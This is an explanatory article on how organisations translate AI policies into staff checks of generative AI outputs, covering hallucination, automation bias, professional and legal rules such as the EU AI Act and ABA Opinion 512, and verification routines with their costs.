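# How organisations turn AI policy into staff checks on model outputs

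## From written policy to a check on one output

Generative AI tools produce text, code and summaries in response to written requests. Most of those used in offices run on large language models, which learn statistical patterns from huge amounts of text and compose new text from them. These tools make mistakes, including a notorious kind called hallucination, which is plausible generated content that is false or that the relevant source does not support. Examples include an invented court case with a docket number and a footnote that credits a genuine report with a figure it does not contain. Many organisations that let staff use these tools have an AI policy (written rules on which tools staff may use, for what, and with what checks), and such policies tend to include an instruction to check outputs.

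In an invented case, an analyst at a consultancy must send a client a market briefing by the evening. She asks the firm's approved AI tool for a draft and receives eleven fluent pages containing 40 cited claims: market shares, dates, some regulatory provisions, and a few quotations from annual reports. The only sentence in the firm's policy that applies is "Review all AI output." Five steps separate that sentence from an actual check.

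1. The rule. Someone has written it, and the analyst knows that it exists and roughly what it contains.
2. Its reading for this task. She decides what "review" means for a briefing with 40 citations: reading it through for sense, sampling five claims, or tracing all 40 to their sources.
3. Its place in the workflow. The check gets a time, a person and access to the sources, somewhere between draft and delivery.
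4. The act of checking. She opens a source and compares it with the claim.
5. The record. She notes what she checked, against what, and what she found, so that the manager who gives sign-off (who takes responsibility by name for releasing the briefing) knows what stands behind it.

Real workplaces do not keep these steps so neatly apart, but each can fail while the others hold.

### What can go missing at each step

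Staff cannot check an output against a policy they do not know about. Verì (2026), in *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use*, reports interviews at one software company in which 65 staff answered a question about AI policy. Forty-one knew of no policy, 18 knew of one but were unclear on the details, and six said they knew it and followed it. Heavy users were little better informed: 31 of the 36 who rated their AI use at 4 or 5 on a scale from 0 to 5 were unaware or unclear. These figures need some care because one employee did all the interviewing, the respondents were whoever was available and willing, and the answers do not show whether a policy existed. At other organisations, the policy itself may be unfinished. The interviewees in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) ranged from someone at a bank that requires a human in the loop for every AI system to someone at a firm that was rushing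 to write its rules after nearly everyone had begun using the tools.

Even if the analyst knows the sentence, she still has to decide what "review" means here, and people who write a rule can understand such words very differently from people who read it. Hwang, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission*, collected AI policies that clients on freelance platforms had written for their workers, then asked 100 freelancers what each policy permitted. The freelancers consistently misread the permitted scope, especially when a policy allowed AI for "minor" or "major" tasks. Workers considered drafting an email minor, while clients thought it depended on the recipient and considered a message to a customer major. These policies covered permission to use AI rather than checking its output, and freelancers have no colleague nearby to ask. But "review" is no more exact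 than "minor", and the analyst's deadline gives her a reason to choose the less demanding meaning.

A written rule to check "all" outputs also differs from what many people say they do. In the interviews behind *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of participants said they always verify a model's answers, and 51% said they check selectively. They checked for a university essay or professional work, and often didn't for simple facts or matters of no personal consequence. Selective checking is sensible if the person has a good sense of what matters.

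Staff then need time in the working day to do the check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) follows a company whose management had set an AI productivity target for software work, and concludes that human attention and judgement had become the bottleneck. The analyst's firm would face the same bottleneck if managers brought delivery dates forward because drafting now takes minutes, but set aside no hours for review.

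The material a staff member checks an output against can affect whether she catches errors. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of supporting material for people judging answers that an AI tool had extracted from documents: the full source text, retrieved passages, and an explanation written by a language model. The explanations let participants judge quickly, but also fostered misplaced trust and made them less likely to detect errors. Students interviewed for *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026) described other attempts at checking, some more useful than others. One asks the chatbot for a link and then looks up whether the paper exists, which would expose an invented reference but not a real paper that fails to support the claim. Another treats agreement between different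 AI responses as a check, though two responses can share an error. A third had accepted a wrong answer on an unfamiliar point of tax law, and concluded that judging such answers depends on knowing the field.

The record is the easiest step to keep up after the checking behind it has lapsed. If the firm's release form has a box marked "AI output reviewed", the analyst can honestly tick it after one careful read-through or after 40 lookups, and her manager sees the same tick either way. The one-sentence policy leaves the analyst to decide what to check, what to check it against, who does the checking and what record to keep. Some organisations try to settle these matters in advance with a verification routine, a repeatable set of steps that specifies all four.

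### Scepticism, verification and reliance

Much confusion about whether people "check AI" comes from treating different behaviours as one. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews studies of people using AI systems to get something done and distinguishes three behaviours. Scepticism means recognising that a response may be inaccurate or may require verification. Verification means checking the response against one or more other sources, and attempting it is distinct from detecting the error, since someone can check a response and still miss what is wrong. Reliance means that the response affects the user's decision. For work under an AI policy, it helps to count a check as verification only if it uses a source other than the model's own assertion, which excludes asking the tool whether it is sure.

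The analyst's afternoon can show that scepticism, verification and reliance don't always go together. She doubts a growth rate on page three but has no time to look it up, so she relies on it anyway. She cuts a paragraph on import duties because it sounds wrong, and never learns that it was right. She checks a market share against the annual report it came from and finds the number, but misses that it refers to a different country. Her check has failed, and she probably trusts the claim more than she did before. Later she does succeed in finding a discrepancy, but judges it too small to matter and keeps the sentence.

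Staff can also verify an output without doubting it, and a rule to check everything arguably aims to make them do so. Blanchard and colleagues describe a sequence that starts with doubt. A user who becomes sceptical may try to verify the output, and the result may or may not change their reliance. The less often faulty claims raise doubt on their own, the more a policy is needed to get them checked.

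### Why a wrong sentence looks like a right one

Blanchard and colleagues describe two ways doubt can arise. Output-based scepticism starts from something in the response itself, such as an implausible number, an inconsistency or a clash with what the reader already knows. Category-based scepticism starts from knowledge about a type of content, for instance that citations, numerical claims and policy provisions may be more error-prone than the rest, or that errors in them may be more serious.

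Checks that rely on the output alone have few signs of error to go on when the prose is fluent. A language model can write confidently and clearly whether or not the content is accurate, so correct and hallucinated answers can sound equally confident and coherent. A junior colleague who could not find a figure might leave a gap or a query in the margin, but a model may make up a figure and present it in the same tone as the rest of the text.

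Readers also tend to treat polish as evidence of care. This used to be reasonable, because a clear, professional page took effort and often some expertise, so its quality was some evidence of the care behind it. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) uses the term "Fluency Trap" for readers' continued trust in fluent text when it no longer takes that effort to produce. In its experiment, readers with no other signals to go on gave fluent hallucinations a mean score of 6.28 and true text 5.78, a difference well within chance (p = .43). This does not prove that readers see the two as equal, but a working cue would have made the hallucinations score clearly below the true text, and they did not score lower at all. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) similarly reports that evaluators recognised errors less well as answers became more plausible and more fluent.

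Sometimes the reader misses a cue that is present. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion and give too little weight to evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses essentially this definition and finds evidence of the bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of older research on automated aids, explains that the bias produces errors of omission and errors of commission. The analyst commits an error of omission if she overlooks a problem because the tool didn't flag it, and an error of commission if she acts on the tool's wrong claim even though a figure in the client's file contradicts it.

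Parasuraman and Manzey treat complacency, or paying less attention to what the automation is doing, as a closely related problem. It appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention, and it affects experts as well as novices. Simple practice does not remove it, so organisations can't rely on staff getting used to the tools. Still, neither tendency is fixed. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and accountability, all of which an organisation can partly control.

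### Why rules and practice drift apart

Gaps between written rules and daily work are much older than AI. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, a founding paper of institutional theory in sociology, Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued that organisations adopt many formal structures because law, the professions and public opinion regard them as the mark of a proper organisation. Having these structures brings legitimacy and resources, whether or not they improve efficiency. Problems arise when the structures are applied to daily work, because general rules often do not fit specific cases, following them costs money, and close inspection would create a record of the mismatch.

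The organisation gets around this problem by decoupling its formal rules from its daily practice. Managers delegate to professionals, state goals vaguely and make inspection a formality. The arrangement depends on what Meyer and Rowan call a "logic of confidence and good faith", the working assumption that colleagues are performing their roles properly.

"Review all AI output" fits this description well. The firm can show the sentence to a client or a regulator, and almost any behaviour satisfies it. The manager assumes that the analyst has done her job, and asking to see the 40 sources would imply that he doubts it. Meyer and Rowan do not regard this as fraud. They suggest that good faith may even be the most reasonable way to get people's best efforts when the rules do not match the work. They expected decoupling to be strongest where outputs are hard to appraise, as in schools, and weaker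 where customers can inspect the product. An AI-assisted briefing falls between these, because checking the source easily exposes a false citation that a reader would otherwise easily miss.

A firm can also follow its own rule faithfully and gain little from it. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, distinguish the gap between policy and practice from the gap between means and ends, which they consider more prevalent and more consequential. Suppose every analyst reads every draft from start to finish, as the policy requires, but errors get through because reading alone does not reveal them. The firm then has a gap between means and ends even though its practice matches its policy. *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (2026) goes further, proposing that adding layers of AI governance can disperse authority until an organisation has less operational control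 than before. This argument is theoretical and has not yet been tested.

Erik Hollnagel, a safety researcher, describes a similar gap without appealing to legitimacy. In *Can We Ever Imagine How Work Is Done?* (2017), written for an aviation safety magazine, he contrasts work-as-imagined, people's assumptions about how they or others should do a job, with work-as-done, how the job actually goes. People typically write procedures away from the workplace and without up-to-date knowledge of it, so they have to imagine the conditions as well as the task. Whoever wrote the consultancy's policy may have pictured a one-page summary and a reader with a free hour, but the analyst has 40 claims to check, several sources behind paywalls and a client waiting.

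Hollnagel holds that nobody can prescribe work precisely, in practice or in principle. He treats the difference between the written rule and how people actually work as information about what shapes the work, and would use it to keep the variation within acceptable limits. Because working conditions keep changing, he would neither force people to follow the rule nor simply rewrite it to match what they do.

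If the rule-writers do not know how the work is done, telling them should help, because they will learn about the paywalls and buy access. If the vagueness is useful to the organisation, its managers have a reason not to find out, and better information will change little. Both accounts can be true of one firm. Skipped checks are consistent with either account, but how managers respond when they learn of them might help distinguish the two.

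### What each kind of evidence can show

Policy documents, laws and professional rules show what an organisation or regulator requires, but not whether anyone complies. Surveys and interviews can show whether staff know the rule and how they interpret it, and can capture doubts that are not recorded elsewhere. They are weakest as evidence of the checking itself. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 people in the United States. In that survey, 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and about three quarters of those who answered a question on checking said that they check at least some of the time. The 70% figure is decent evidence of public scepticism. The answers on checking are self-reports of attempts to verify output, give only a loose measure of frequency, and cannot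 show how many of those attempts would have caught an error.

Experiments can measure whether checks succeed, because the researcher can plant an error and knows where it is. But the setting is artificial. Participants usually have no client to lose, and they may check more than usual because someone is watching, or less because nothing depends on the result. Many experiments also record only the final outcome. Nearly every study in the review by Blanchard and colleagues measured reliance, but few measured scepticism or verification directly, so a result may show that people accepted a wrong answer but not whether they checked it.

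Logs and other work records can cover months of people's real work. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that traces of people consulting sources and revising answers may offer a more direct view of the process than satisfaction or confidence ratings. A log could show that the analyst opened 12 of her 40 sources, but not how closely she read them, and it would omit any report she consulted on paper.

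Court rulings, regulators' decisions and press reports cover errors that passed every check and reached a client, a court, a patient or the public. They can give an unusually full account of how one output was handled, from the written rule to the final signature, because someone had to explain it afterwards. But these records exist only because somebody eventually noticed the error, and they don't count the drafts that staff checked properly or the wrong ones that nobody has caught. However many accumulate, they can't be used to calculate an error rate.

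## What written policies, laws and professional rules ask of staff

An instruction to check AI output can be too vague for anyone to break or exact enough for an outsider to find out later whether anyone followed it, and a few words can make much of the difference. The 2023 version of *Generative AI for Organizational Use*, a checklist from the Future of Privacy Forum, a US privacy think tank, for organisations writing their own rules, recommended systems to "remind employees to verify" outputs. The 2024 version recommended systems to verify them. A banner on the chatbot's login page would satisfy the 2023 wording. The 2024 wording calls for a person or software to do the checking, but the guide does not specify who should check, which source they should use, or what they should record.

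### How five documents word the duty to check

The Future of Privacy Forum's guide is a template. Rules and guidance for working professionals are firmer about who must check model outputs, but have some of the same gaps.

In its August 2023 guidance on generative AI, the Associated Press told its journalists to treat any output as unvetted source material and to apply the agency's existing sourcing standards to it. The instruction is short because reporters already know how to handle unvetted material. They look for its origin, seek confirmation from someone they trust, and leave it out if doubts remain. The same instruction would be much less useful to a consultancy unless its analysts had comparable standards.

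The guidance on AI for judges in England and Wales was first issued in December 2023 and revised in 2025. Judges must check the accuracy of any information from an AI tool before they use or rely on it, and they are personally responsible for material produced in their name. The guidance also warns that the tools are a poor way to find new information that the user cannot verify independently, which steers judges away from tasks where checking would be hardest. It does not require judges to log their checks, and they do not generally have to describe the research behind a judgment.

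In hospitals and surgeries, ambient scribing software listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. NHS England's 2025 guidance on these products says clinicians should review the drafts and organisations should meet DCB0160, a national clinical safety standard that calls for a hazard log and a safety case. An inspector can ask to see both documents, but they cover the product and how the organisation introduced it. They don't show whether clinicians read the notes carefully before accepting them.

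The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, gives more detail than the others on how much checking is enough. It says the degree of independent verification depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who uses a tool to summarise a large set of long contracts would not necessarily have to read them all if she had already read a smaller subset herself and found the tool's summaries of those contracts accurate. The opinion is stricter about court documents. Before filing, lawyers must review the output, including its analysis and citations, and correct misstatements of law or fact, omissions of controlling authority and misleading arguments.

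The contract example is close to a procedure that someone could audit, because it specifies both the material to check and the source to compare it with. It doesn't specify how large the subset should be or how many errors would be too many. If the vendor replaces the underlying model, or the next batch contains leases instead of supply agreements, the earlier result may be weak evidence of how accurate the new summaries are.

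| Document | What to check | Who checks | Against what | Record of the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Privacy Forum, 2024 guide | Accuracy, timeliness, bias, possible infringement; security of code | "Appropriate personnel" for code, otherwise open | Not specified | None specified, though staff should have norms for documenting AI use |
| Associated Press | Information considered for publication | The journalist | Existing sourcing standards | None specified |
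| Guidance for judges | Any information the judge uses or relies on | The judge | Not specified | None specified |
| NHS England | The drafted clinical note | The clinician | In practice, usually the clinician's knowledge of the consultation | Safety documents for the product, not for each note |
| ABA Opinion 512 | Depends on tool and task; analysis and citations before filing | The lawyer | Original contracts in its example; legal authorities for filings | None specified |

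Four of the five put the duty on an identifiable person, but none requires a record that would let an outsider reconstruct a particular check. An instruction that required one might tell the analyst to open the source of every figure and quotation in her briefing and write the page number beside the claim. Her manager, or an auditor a year later, could then pick five claims and check them against the cited pages.

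Organisations have decent reasons to write looser policies. A single policy has to cover both tax memoranda and party invitations, and a detailed rule for one would be absurd for the other. Lawyers may also advise against detail, because if a firm breaks its own specific rule, its opponents in a lawsuit can use the breach as evidence.

### The approval path

Other people have usually made several decisions about a draft before the analyst starts checking it. An approval path is the sequence of permissions that a tool, a use or a finished document needs before anyone may use or release it. The Future of Privacy Forum covers many of the early decisions, while laws and professional rules add to the later ones. The following path is fairly complete and draws on these documents and ordinary office practice.

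1. Allowed tools. Procurement, product review and risk staff agree on criteria, then approve or refuse each product. They should also look at new AI features in software that the organisation already has, and at the data behind a tool, since tools do not all carry the same risks.
2. Registration of the use. An employee who wants to do something that the list of permitted uses does not cover takes it to a designated contact, who decides or passes it on. If the organisation keeps a register, the use goes into it.
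3. Risk tier. Compliance or legal staff decide how much scrutiny the use needs. The Forum suggests that uses with heightened risks may warrant review in advance, including legal review.
4. Training before access. The employer decides what staff must learn about how the tools work, where they fail and what harm they could do. The Forum accepts that a full programme may not be feasible where staff are already using the tools. In that case it recommends, as a minimum, a team from several departments that tells everyone which uses are acceptable and which are prohibited.
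5. Disclosure. Designated managers set the norms for documenting AI use and telling others about it. A client's contract, a court's order or a statute may take the decision out of their hands.
6. Sign-off. A partner or manager decides whether the finished work can go out.

The first four decisions come before the model produces any output. They can keep confidential data out of an unsuitable product and stop an employee from using a chatbot to rank job applicants, but they can't establish whether a market share figure in the output is correct. Staff could easily mistake "approved" for a judgement on quality, when the people who approved the tool may have examined only its security and contract terms.

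Risk tiers have a related weakness. Organisations assign them by type of work, but the stakes depend on how the recipient uses that work. A general market briefing looks low-risk until the client uses it to price an acquisition. If the client's plans change after registration, the analyst may be the only person at the firm who knows, so the process needs to let her reopen the tier decision.

### What the EU AI Act requires, and from when

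The EU's AI Act distinguishes providers, who develop AI systems or market them under their own names, from deployers, who use them under their own authority in professional work. The analyst's consultancy would be a deployer if it operated in the EU. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, was the first law to amend the Act. *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, describes the postponement of duties for high-risk systems as the most consequential change.

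Article 4 of the AI Act has applied to every provider and deployer since 2 February 2025, whatever the risk of the system. It concerns AI literacy, the skills and understanding that people need to use AI systems in an informed way and recognise the harm they can cause. Organisations originally had to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", that staff had sufficient AI literacy. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that this duty has been softened. Organisations must now take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but need not guarantee any specific level in any individual.

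According to the preamble to the European Union's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the stricter duty did not suit every type of organisation and added to the burden on smaller ones in particular. A firm can still meet Article 4 with a demanding course on invented citations, but it could probably do so with much less. Neither version of the article requires anyone to check an output.

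Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems only, such as those that filter job applications, score creditworthiness or evaluate students. It mainly binds the provider, who must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The provider must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, which the article explicitly names.

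It is doubtful that awareness of automation bias can do much to prevent it. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Awareness is also hard to enforce, because an inspector can establish that a bank warned its loan officers about the bias, but not that an officer had the warning in mind when she accepted a particular recommendation.

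Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system operates, and generally keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. They may otherwise organise their staff as they see fit. An auditor could ask for the overseer's name, training record and logs, but Article 26 does not specify how many outputs the overseer should examine or what to compare them with.

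The Act is far more exact about remote biometric identification, in which a system identifies people at a distance by their faces or other physical traits. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Under Article 12, the system's logs must be able to record who these people were. The Act does not specify what source they should check the match against. A large exception covers law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where EU or national law can remove the two-person requirement if it considers the requirement disproportionate.

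Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 applies yet. For the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including recruitment and credit scoring, the date has moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and lifts, it has moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The European Union says late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities have made the compliance burden heavier than it expected. Organisations preparing early should check which version of the Act their guidance follows. The *Human oversight guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, refers to the June 2024 version, while the European Commission's *Article 14* page uses the consolidated text of 27 July 2026.

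A market briefing would fall outside both articles even after those dates. Whether a system is on the high-risk list depends largely on its intended use, so a legal research tool intended for judges can be on the list while a similar one intended for law firms is not. Much ordinary drafting by office staff will therefore never come under the Act's oversight rules, even if an error in it would be serious for the client.

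### Supervision and signature in legal practice

American lawyers have older duties that do not depend on a list of high-risk systems. These duties appear in the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which states adopt and adapt as binding rules. Rule 5.1 requires partners and other managers to make reasonable efforts to ensure that their firm has measures giving reasonable assurance that its lawyers follow the professional rules. A lawyer who directly supervises another must make reasonable efforts to ensure that the other lawyer follows them. Rule 5.3 creates similar duties for the work of paralegals and other non-lawyers.

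Opinion 512 applies both rules to generative AI. Managers must set clear policies on permitted use, and supervisors must make reasonable efforts, including training, to see that lawyers and other staff meet their professional obligations when they use the tools. The opinion is advisory, but a disciplinary body would have good reason to consult it when deciding what counts as reasonable.

A junior's false citation does not automatically put the supervisor in breach. Under Rule 5.1, a supervisor is responsible for another lawyer's violation if she ordered or knowingly ratified it, or if she learned of it in time to avoid or limit the consequences and failed to act. She can also breach her own duty by making no reasonable effort to supervise. A firm with a written policy to "review all AI output" might struggle to show reasonable efforts if it never asked staff how they did so.

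Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires at least one attorney of record, or a party without a lawyer, to sign every pleading, written motion and similar paper in a US federal civil case. Whoever presents the paper certifies, after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances, that its legal contentions have a basis in existing law or in a serious argument for changing it, and that its factual contentions have evidentiary support or are likely to have it after further investigation. The rule does not mention AI, but judges have used it to sanction lawyers for citations that a chatbot invented.

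A lawyer can sign a filing without checking it, just as someone at the consultancy can tick the box on the release form, but the signature is a stronger safeguard for two reasons. Rule 11 defines what the signer is certifying, and the opposing lawyer has a strong incentive to look up the cases, whereas the analyst's client may never open a footnote. Rule 11 also makes the firm jointly responsible for its lawyers' violations except in unusual circumstances, which gives partners a reason to care about checks that others perform.

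### What AI developers require of their customers

The companies that supply the models also set conditions, in usage policies that customers accept with the service. Anthropic's policy, as of September 2025, has extra requirements for high-risk uses in fields such as law, healthcare, insurance, finance, employment and journalism. A qualified professional in the field must review the content or decision before the customer releases or finalises it, and the customer must disclose that AI was involved. These requirements apply only to consumer-facing uses, so they would not cover a briefing from one business to another.

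OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, prohibit tailored advice that requires a licence, such as legal or medical advice, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. They also prohibit automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review.

Anthropic's policy calls for review by a qualified professional in the relevant field, while OpenAI's rule on high-stakes decisions calls only for a human. Neither policy sets out how the reviewer should test an answer or what evidence of the review the customer should keep. A developer can suspend a customer that breaks the terms, but it will rarely know whether, for example, a doctor read the text before a patient did. The main effect of these clauses is probably to assign responsibility to the customer before anything goes wrong.

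### Does a rule on human oversight supply any oversight?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a US scholar of technology and public policy, surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms in government decisions and argued that such policies can do harm. He reads the evidence as suggesting that people cannot reliably perform the functions these policies give them. They often fail to spot the algorithm's errors, and when they override it, they may make the decision worse.

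He also argues that a promise of human oversight lends legitimacy to a flawed or controversial system and makes it easier for an agency to adopt, since a person will supposedly catch the mistakes. When a mistake gets through, the agency and the vendor can shift the blame to that person, a front-line employee who had little real power to prevent it.

Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed form of oversight works, before adopting it. The public would then review this justification through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only with approval.

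Defenders of the AI Act can fairly answer that, as written, it does not depend on the overseer alone. High-risk systems must also meet accuracy and robustness requirements, and Article 14 gives human oversight a particular role where risks persist despite the other safeguards. This has little bearing on a consultancy whose tools fall outside the high-risk rules.

Evidence that people are poor at correcting predictions may not apply to checking citations in office work. An official looking at a risk score has to judge whether a stranger will commit another crime, which nobody can look up at the time. An analyst can catch a wrong market share by checking the annual report. The evidence probably does apply to the analyst's harder judgements, such as whether a draft gives a fair account of a competitor's prospects.

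This reply addresses only the first half of Green's argument. Even where a check could work, a firm may adopt an unreliable tool because its policy requires a review, even though nobody has time to do it. His remedy adapts quite well to a private firm. Before telling clients that a human reviews everything, the consultancy could plant errors in a few drafts and count how many its reviewers find. Without such a test, its managers are assuming that reviewers catch errors, which Green gives them good reason to doubt.

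### What the wording leaves unknown

Published policies are a biased sample because organisations choose which documents to show outsiders, and those tend to be the general ones. A team's working checklist may be much stricter than the public policy, or may not exist. Omissions are also hard to interpret. If a newsroom's AI guidance doesn't require records, older house rules may still require its editors to keep notes.

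Staff may still be following a policy based on an older version of the law. For example, a company that wrote its training policy around the original Article 4 of the EU AI Act may still promise a "sufficient level" of AI literacy, which the law no longer requires.

None of the five documents compared here sets aside time for the checks it requires, which is their largest omission. A lawyer's written duty is the same whether they have a free afternoon to check 12 citations or must check 60 before a five o'clock filing deadline.

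## How verification routines are designed and what they cost

A firm that sets aside time for checking must also decide how staff should use it. The analyst with a 40-claim briefing could open every source, open a few, check the references with software or ask a colleague to review the briefing. Each choice takes a different amount of time and catches different errors. Six routines cover most of the options, and organisations often combine them. Auditors and nurses used versions of several long before generative AI, and their professional guidance usually explains the method more precisely than an AI policy does.

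### Checking each claim at its source

Most of the other routines build on this one.

1. Mark every statement in the draft that could be wrong, including figures, dates, quotations and legal provisions.
2. Open the source behind each statement. If the draft cites none, find one or cut the statement.
3. Find the relevant passage and compare it with the draft, including the unit, the year, the country and any qualification.
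4. Write the page number and the result beside the claim, and correct or delete whatever fails.

Step 2 catches invented references, and step 3 catches wrong figures. Step 3 also catches real sources that do not support the claim, provided the checker reads the passage closely. A checker in a hurry can easily stop after seeing that the source exists.

A reviewer can open all 40 sources and still leave errors in the draft. Auditors of US public companies follow *AS 2315*, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's standard on sampling. The version that applies until 15 December 2026 warns that an auditor may examine every transaction and still miss a misstatement, because the procedure was unsuitable or the auditor did not recognise the error.

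This routine does not catch omissions. If the briefing leaves out a competitor that entered the market last spring, the analyst has no claim to look up. Auditors have the same difficulty with sales that a company never recorded, and the PCAOB recommends starting from records that would include the missing items, such as shipping documents. The analyst could likewise check the draft against a regulator's list of licensed firms. She would have to know which list to use, and she could not rely on the model alone to identify it.

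### Checking by risk tier

In a tiered routine, the analyst sorts the claims before she opens any sources. The top tier holds the claims that would do the most damage if wrong and those the tool is most likely to get wrong, and she checks all of them at the source. She checks a sample of the middle tier and only reads through the rest. A market size that the client will use to set a price belongs in the top tier, but a competitor's founding year probably does not.

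Similarly, the PCAOB expects auditors to individually examine any item for which they cannot justify the risk of sampling, such as one whose misstatement could by itself exceed the tolerable amount. They may sample from the remainder. Tiers suit drafts in which a few claims carry most of the risk. However, the analyst misses errors in claims that looked harmless, and she is unlikely to discover that she chose the wrong tier because she never opens the sources for those claims.

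A firm might ask the AI tool to state how confident it is in each claim, then use those answers to decide what staff review. Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, tested this on six document tasks from financial services, using four models. With a plain tool, which gave no confidence levels, reviewers would have to check all of the output to keep remaining errors within 1%. When the tool had to cite a passage and state its confidence, they would have to check 49%, and the 1% limit held on unseen cases in 17 of 20 configurations.

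That average is a poor guide to the analyst's briefing. The closest of the six tasks to hers was summarising long filings, and there the models' stated confidence separated right statements from wrong ones barely better than chance. The study is also small, and its sole author chose the acceptance limits himself.

### Random sampling

The analyst numbers the claims, picks ten with a random number generator, and checks them at the source. She should decide beforehand what she will do if one fails, since it is tempting to fix only that claim and send the draft.

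Two of the PCAOB's auditing rules are also useful here. First, auditors project the errors they find to the whole population, so $3,000 of overstatement in a sample of every twentieth item suggests about $60,000 in total. Second, they cannot disregard an item just because its documents are missing. If their conclusion would change if that item were wrong, they look for other evidence. An analyst who hits a paywall and checks an easier claim instead breaks the second rule, and her sample will probably show a lower error rate than the draft really has.

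Sampling is good for learning how often a tool errs across many drafts, but much worse for establishing that a particular draft is free of errors. If exactly one of a draft's 40 claims is wrong, a random sample of ten will include it only a quarter of the time. Auditors can often accept that risk, because a missing approval does not necessarily mean that the payment was wrong. PCAOB suggests that they might tolerate a 5% rate of deviations from a company's internal controls, or 10% where they want less assurance from the sample. A lawyer filing a brief can't tolerate a 5% rate of invented cases.

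### A second reader

When two people check the same draft, how they do it matters. *Independent Double Checks*, guidance from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a patient-safety organisation, requires each person to check separately without knowing the other's results. For chemotherapy, a pharmacist recalculates the dose and prepares the syringe, then a nurse goes back to the order and recalculates the dose before comparing results. If a nurse instead holds up a syringe and asks a colleague to confirm that it contains five units of insulin, the colleague already knows what answer to expect.

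In an office, the second reader would get the draft and access to the sources, but not the analyst's ticks. Sharing her page numbers would make the second check much faster, but it would also lead the reader to the passage she chose, which may be the wrong one.

ISMP also recommends a checklist that specifies exactly what to compare. In one simulation ISMP cites, a prompt to verify patient identifiers raised detection of wrong-patient errors from 15% to 80%. The second reader would be better instructed to "confirm the country and year of each market share" than to "check the figures".

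A second reader is most useful for catching slips, such as a miscalculated total, because another person will rarely make the same one. A second reader helps less when the same thing can mislead both people, as badly designed drug labels can in an example from ISMP. If a popular website misreports a market share and both readers rely on it, they will agree on the wrong number. Both may also overlook an omission, since they start from the same draft.

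### Automated checks

Software can look up whether a cited case or article exists, search a document for the quoted words, confirm that a column adds up, or run tests on code. It flags any failures for a person to review. Because each lookup costs almost nothing, the software can check every reference in every draft, and it is well suited to catching invented citations and altered quotations.

The most serious gap in automated checks is that they can pass a citation to a real source that does not support the claim. Ahuja's citation test checked only whether the quoted passage appeared in the document, so a genuine quotation about the wrong year would pass. Similarly, a program can pass all its tests and still fail in a situation that none of them covers. Automated checks also raise false alarms. In Ahuja's study, converting the filings to another format caused a fifth of the apparent citation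 failures.

Checks can be automated further by having the AI tool reread its own output against the source. Ahuja found that this reduced the share needing human review only from 49% to 44%, while the 1% error limit held in 16 of 20 configurations instead of 17. It took 2.3 times as long as the plain tool, with no detectable gain in accuracy. *Sherlock* (2025) reports that in tests of automated workflows, more expensive verifiers did not reliably improve accuracy, and badly applied ones sometimes reduced it.

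### A release gate with a named signatory

Under a release gate, a document cannot be sent until someone signs off on it. The analyst fills in a form listing the claims she checked, the sources she checked them against, and the claims that remain unchecked. The signatory reads the form, opens a few of the sources, and either signs or sends the draft back.

This routine mainly catches missing work, such as a draft nobody has checked or a table whose source nobody could open. It will miss almost any individual error if the signatory relies on the form alone.

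A sign-off needs precise wording. *Procedural and documentation variations in intravenous infusion administration* covers policies at 16 hospital trusts in England. Under one trust's policy, a second signature was meant to confirm the right patient, the right drug and the correct pump settings, but nurses in a focus group thought it confirmed only the contents of the bag or syringe. For a check on a model's output, "I opened the sources for claims 4, 11 and 19 and they support the text" would leave less room for such misunderstanding than "reviewed".

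### When a check pays for itself

A simple model can show whether these routines are worth their cost. Suppose each claim has a probability *p* of being wrong, a check takes *c* minutes and catches an error with probability *d*, and an escaped error costs *L*. It helps to express *L* in minutes of staff time too. Checking one claim prevents an expected loss of *p* × *d* × *L*, so it pays when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

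Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of claims are wrong (*p* = 0.02), a check catches 90% of errors (*d* = 0.9), and each check takes three minutes (*c* = 3). The break-even value of *L* is then 3 ÷ (0.02 × 0.9), or about 167 minutes. If the firm loses more than that to apologies, corrections and lost business when an error escapes, the analyst should check.

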